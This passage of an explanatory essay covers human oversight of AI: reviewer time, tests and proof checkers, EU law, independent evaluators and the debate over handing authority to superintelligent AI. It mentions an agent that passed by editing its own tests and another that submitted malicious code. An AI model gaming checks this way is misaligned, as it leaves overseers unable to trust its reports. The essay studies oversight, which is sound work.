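Reviewers need time as well. Someone who must decide 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. But time isn't enough, as the experiment with Recchia's freelancers showed. Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, though none of the human-oversight experiments described above tested its effect. The open-source maintainer who turned down an agent's malicious code in July 2026 had that authority. An employee who has to justify every delay to a manager may approve a doubtful case even after noticing the problem. An organization can check for this pressure by tracking how often managers overturn refusals and what happened in those cases.

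### Tests and proof checkers

Some checks don't depend on anyone's opinion of an answer. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A sound checker rejects a false step however confidently the proof is written and whichever model wrote it, even if other models share the misconception behind the step.

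People still have to check that the formal requirement captures what the program is meant to do. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and asks for a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input. A model that writes both the program and the requirement could leave out that condition, and a valid proof would then not show that the program sorts the list. Someone who understands the program's purpose should read the formal statement and its definitions, and check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. This usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

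Tests also cover only some inputs. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, most of the programs failed at least once after passing all their initial tests. People should choose some of the tests themselves, working from the original requirements, and keep them where the agent can't read or change them. An agent that can edit its own tests can pass without doing the work, as one of the models in METR's logs did.

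Many important questions have no such check. No program can prove that a medical summary emphasizes what matters to the patient, or that a hiring rule is fair. A developer can test parts of the task, such as whether every drug in the summary appears in the patient's record, and leave the rest to people.

### What laws and institutions require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, two people generally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to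 choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so it leaves open how a company would prove that its oversight works.

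Ben Green criticized this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't carry out the oversight they require. Requiring a human overseer can make matters worse, because it gives an agency a reason to adopt a faulty system and someone else to blame when it fails. Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead.

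His proposal puts the burden of proof on the organization that wants to use the system. This fits the evidence on human reviewers, but it would delay some systems that make better decisions than the people they replace. An agency may not be able to collect realistic evidence without a trial, so a workable version would probably need to allow limited trials, with planted errors and a way to reverse decisions.

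Britain wants an international agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four aims for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
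- Developers share what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The proposal does not yet include technical standards, which the AI Security Institute is due to publish before the next G20 meeting. The first aim will be difficult to meet. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

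Some independent experts already work inside a developer. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also expects evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate.

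This arrangement gives outsiders information they could never get by testing a released model, but the public can't see all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points where they would most want to check it.

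### Who should make the final decision?

Many developers think AI oversight of AI is unavoidable because people can't keep up with the speed and volume of the work. Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, said in April 2026 that the industry had moved to AI-led cyber defense "overseen by humans", Hembree reports. When an attack can spread within seconds, waiting for a person to approve each response could be more dangerous than letting the system act. This supports leaving individual responses to AI while people decide what the system may do and when to shut it down.

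A larger dispute broke out in November 2026 over whether people should eventually give up those decisions too. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people). Supporters argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should replace most human driving once statistics show the cars are safer.

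Insisting on human decisions can do real harm. If an AI system makes the right treatment decision 99% of the time and doctors do so 95% of the time, leaving 100,000 decisions to the doctors alone means 4,000 more mistakes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

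Other company leaders rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further, arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would also help keep overseers from falling too far behind the systems they oversee.

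Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is still reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

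People can also expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls this expectation the industry's "silent consensus" and urged a Harvard audience to reject it. He said people share it because they think AI control is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who saw no option for humanity but a handover after superintelligence. It was not his preferred outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

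The comparison with self-driving cars works best where people can measure results independently of the AI system. They can use crash records to check whether a car is safer than a human driver, and a government can take the cars off the road if the results get worse. Governing a country offers few comparable trials, and people disagree about what a good result would be. Even if an AI system predicted every consequence correctly, that would not settle whose interests should come first or give the people affected a way to remove the system.

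People can keep final authority without making every decision. A health service could let AI choose treatments for some patients, then compare their outcomes with those of other patients and withdraw the system if they did worse. But people can use that authority only if they can tell when something has gone wrong. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough to tell. Amodei sees a similar danger in letting AI systems build their successors with too little supervision, because AI abilities could then advance faster than people can control or adapt to them.
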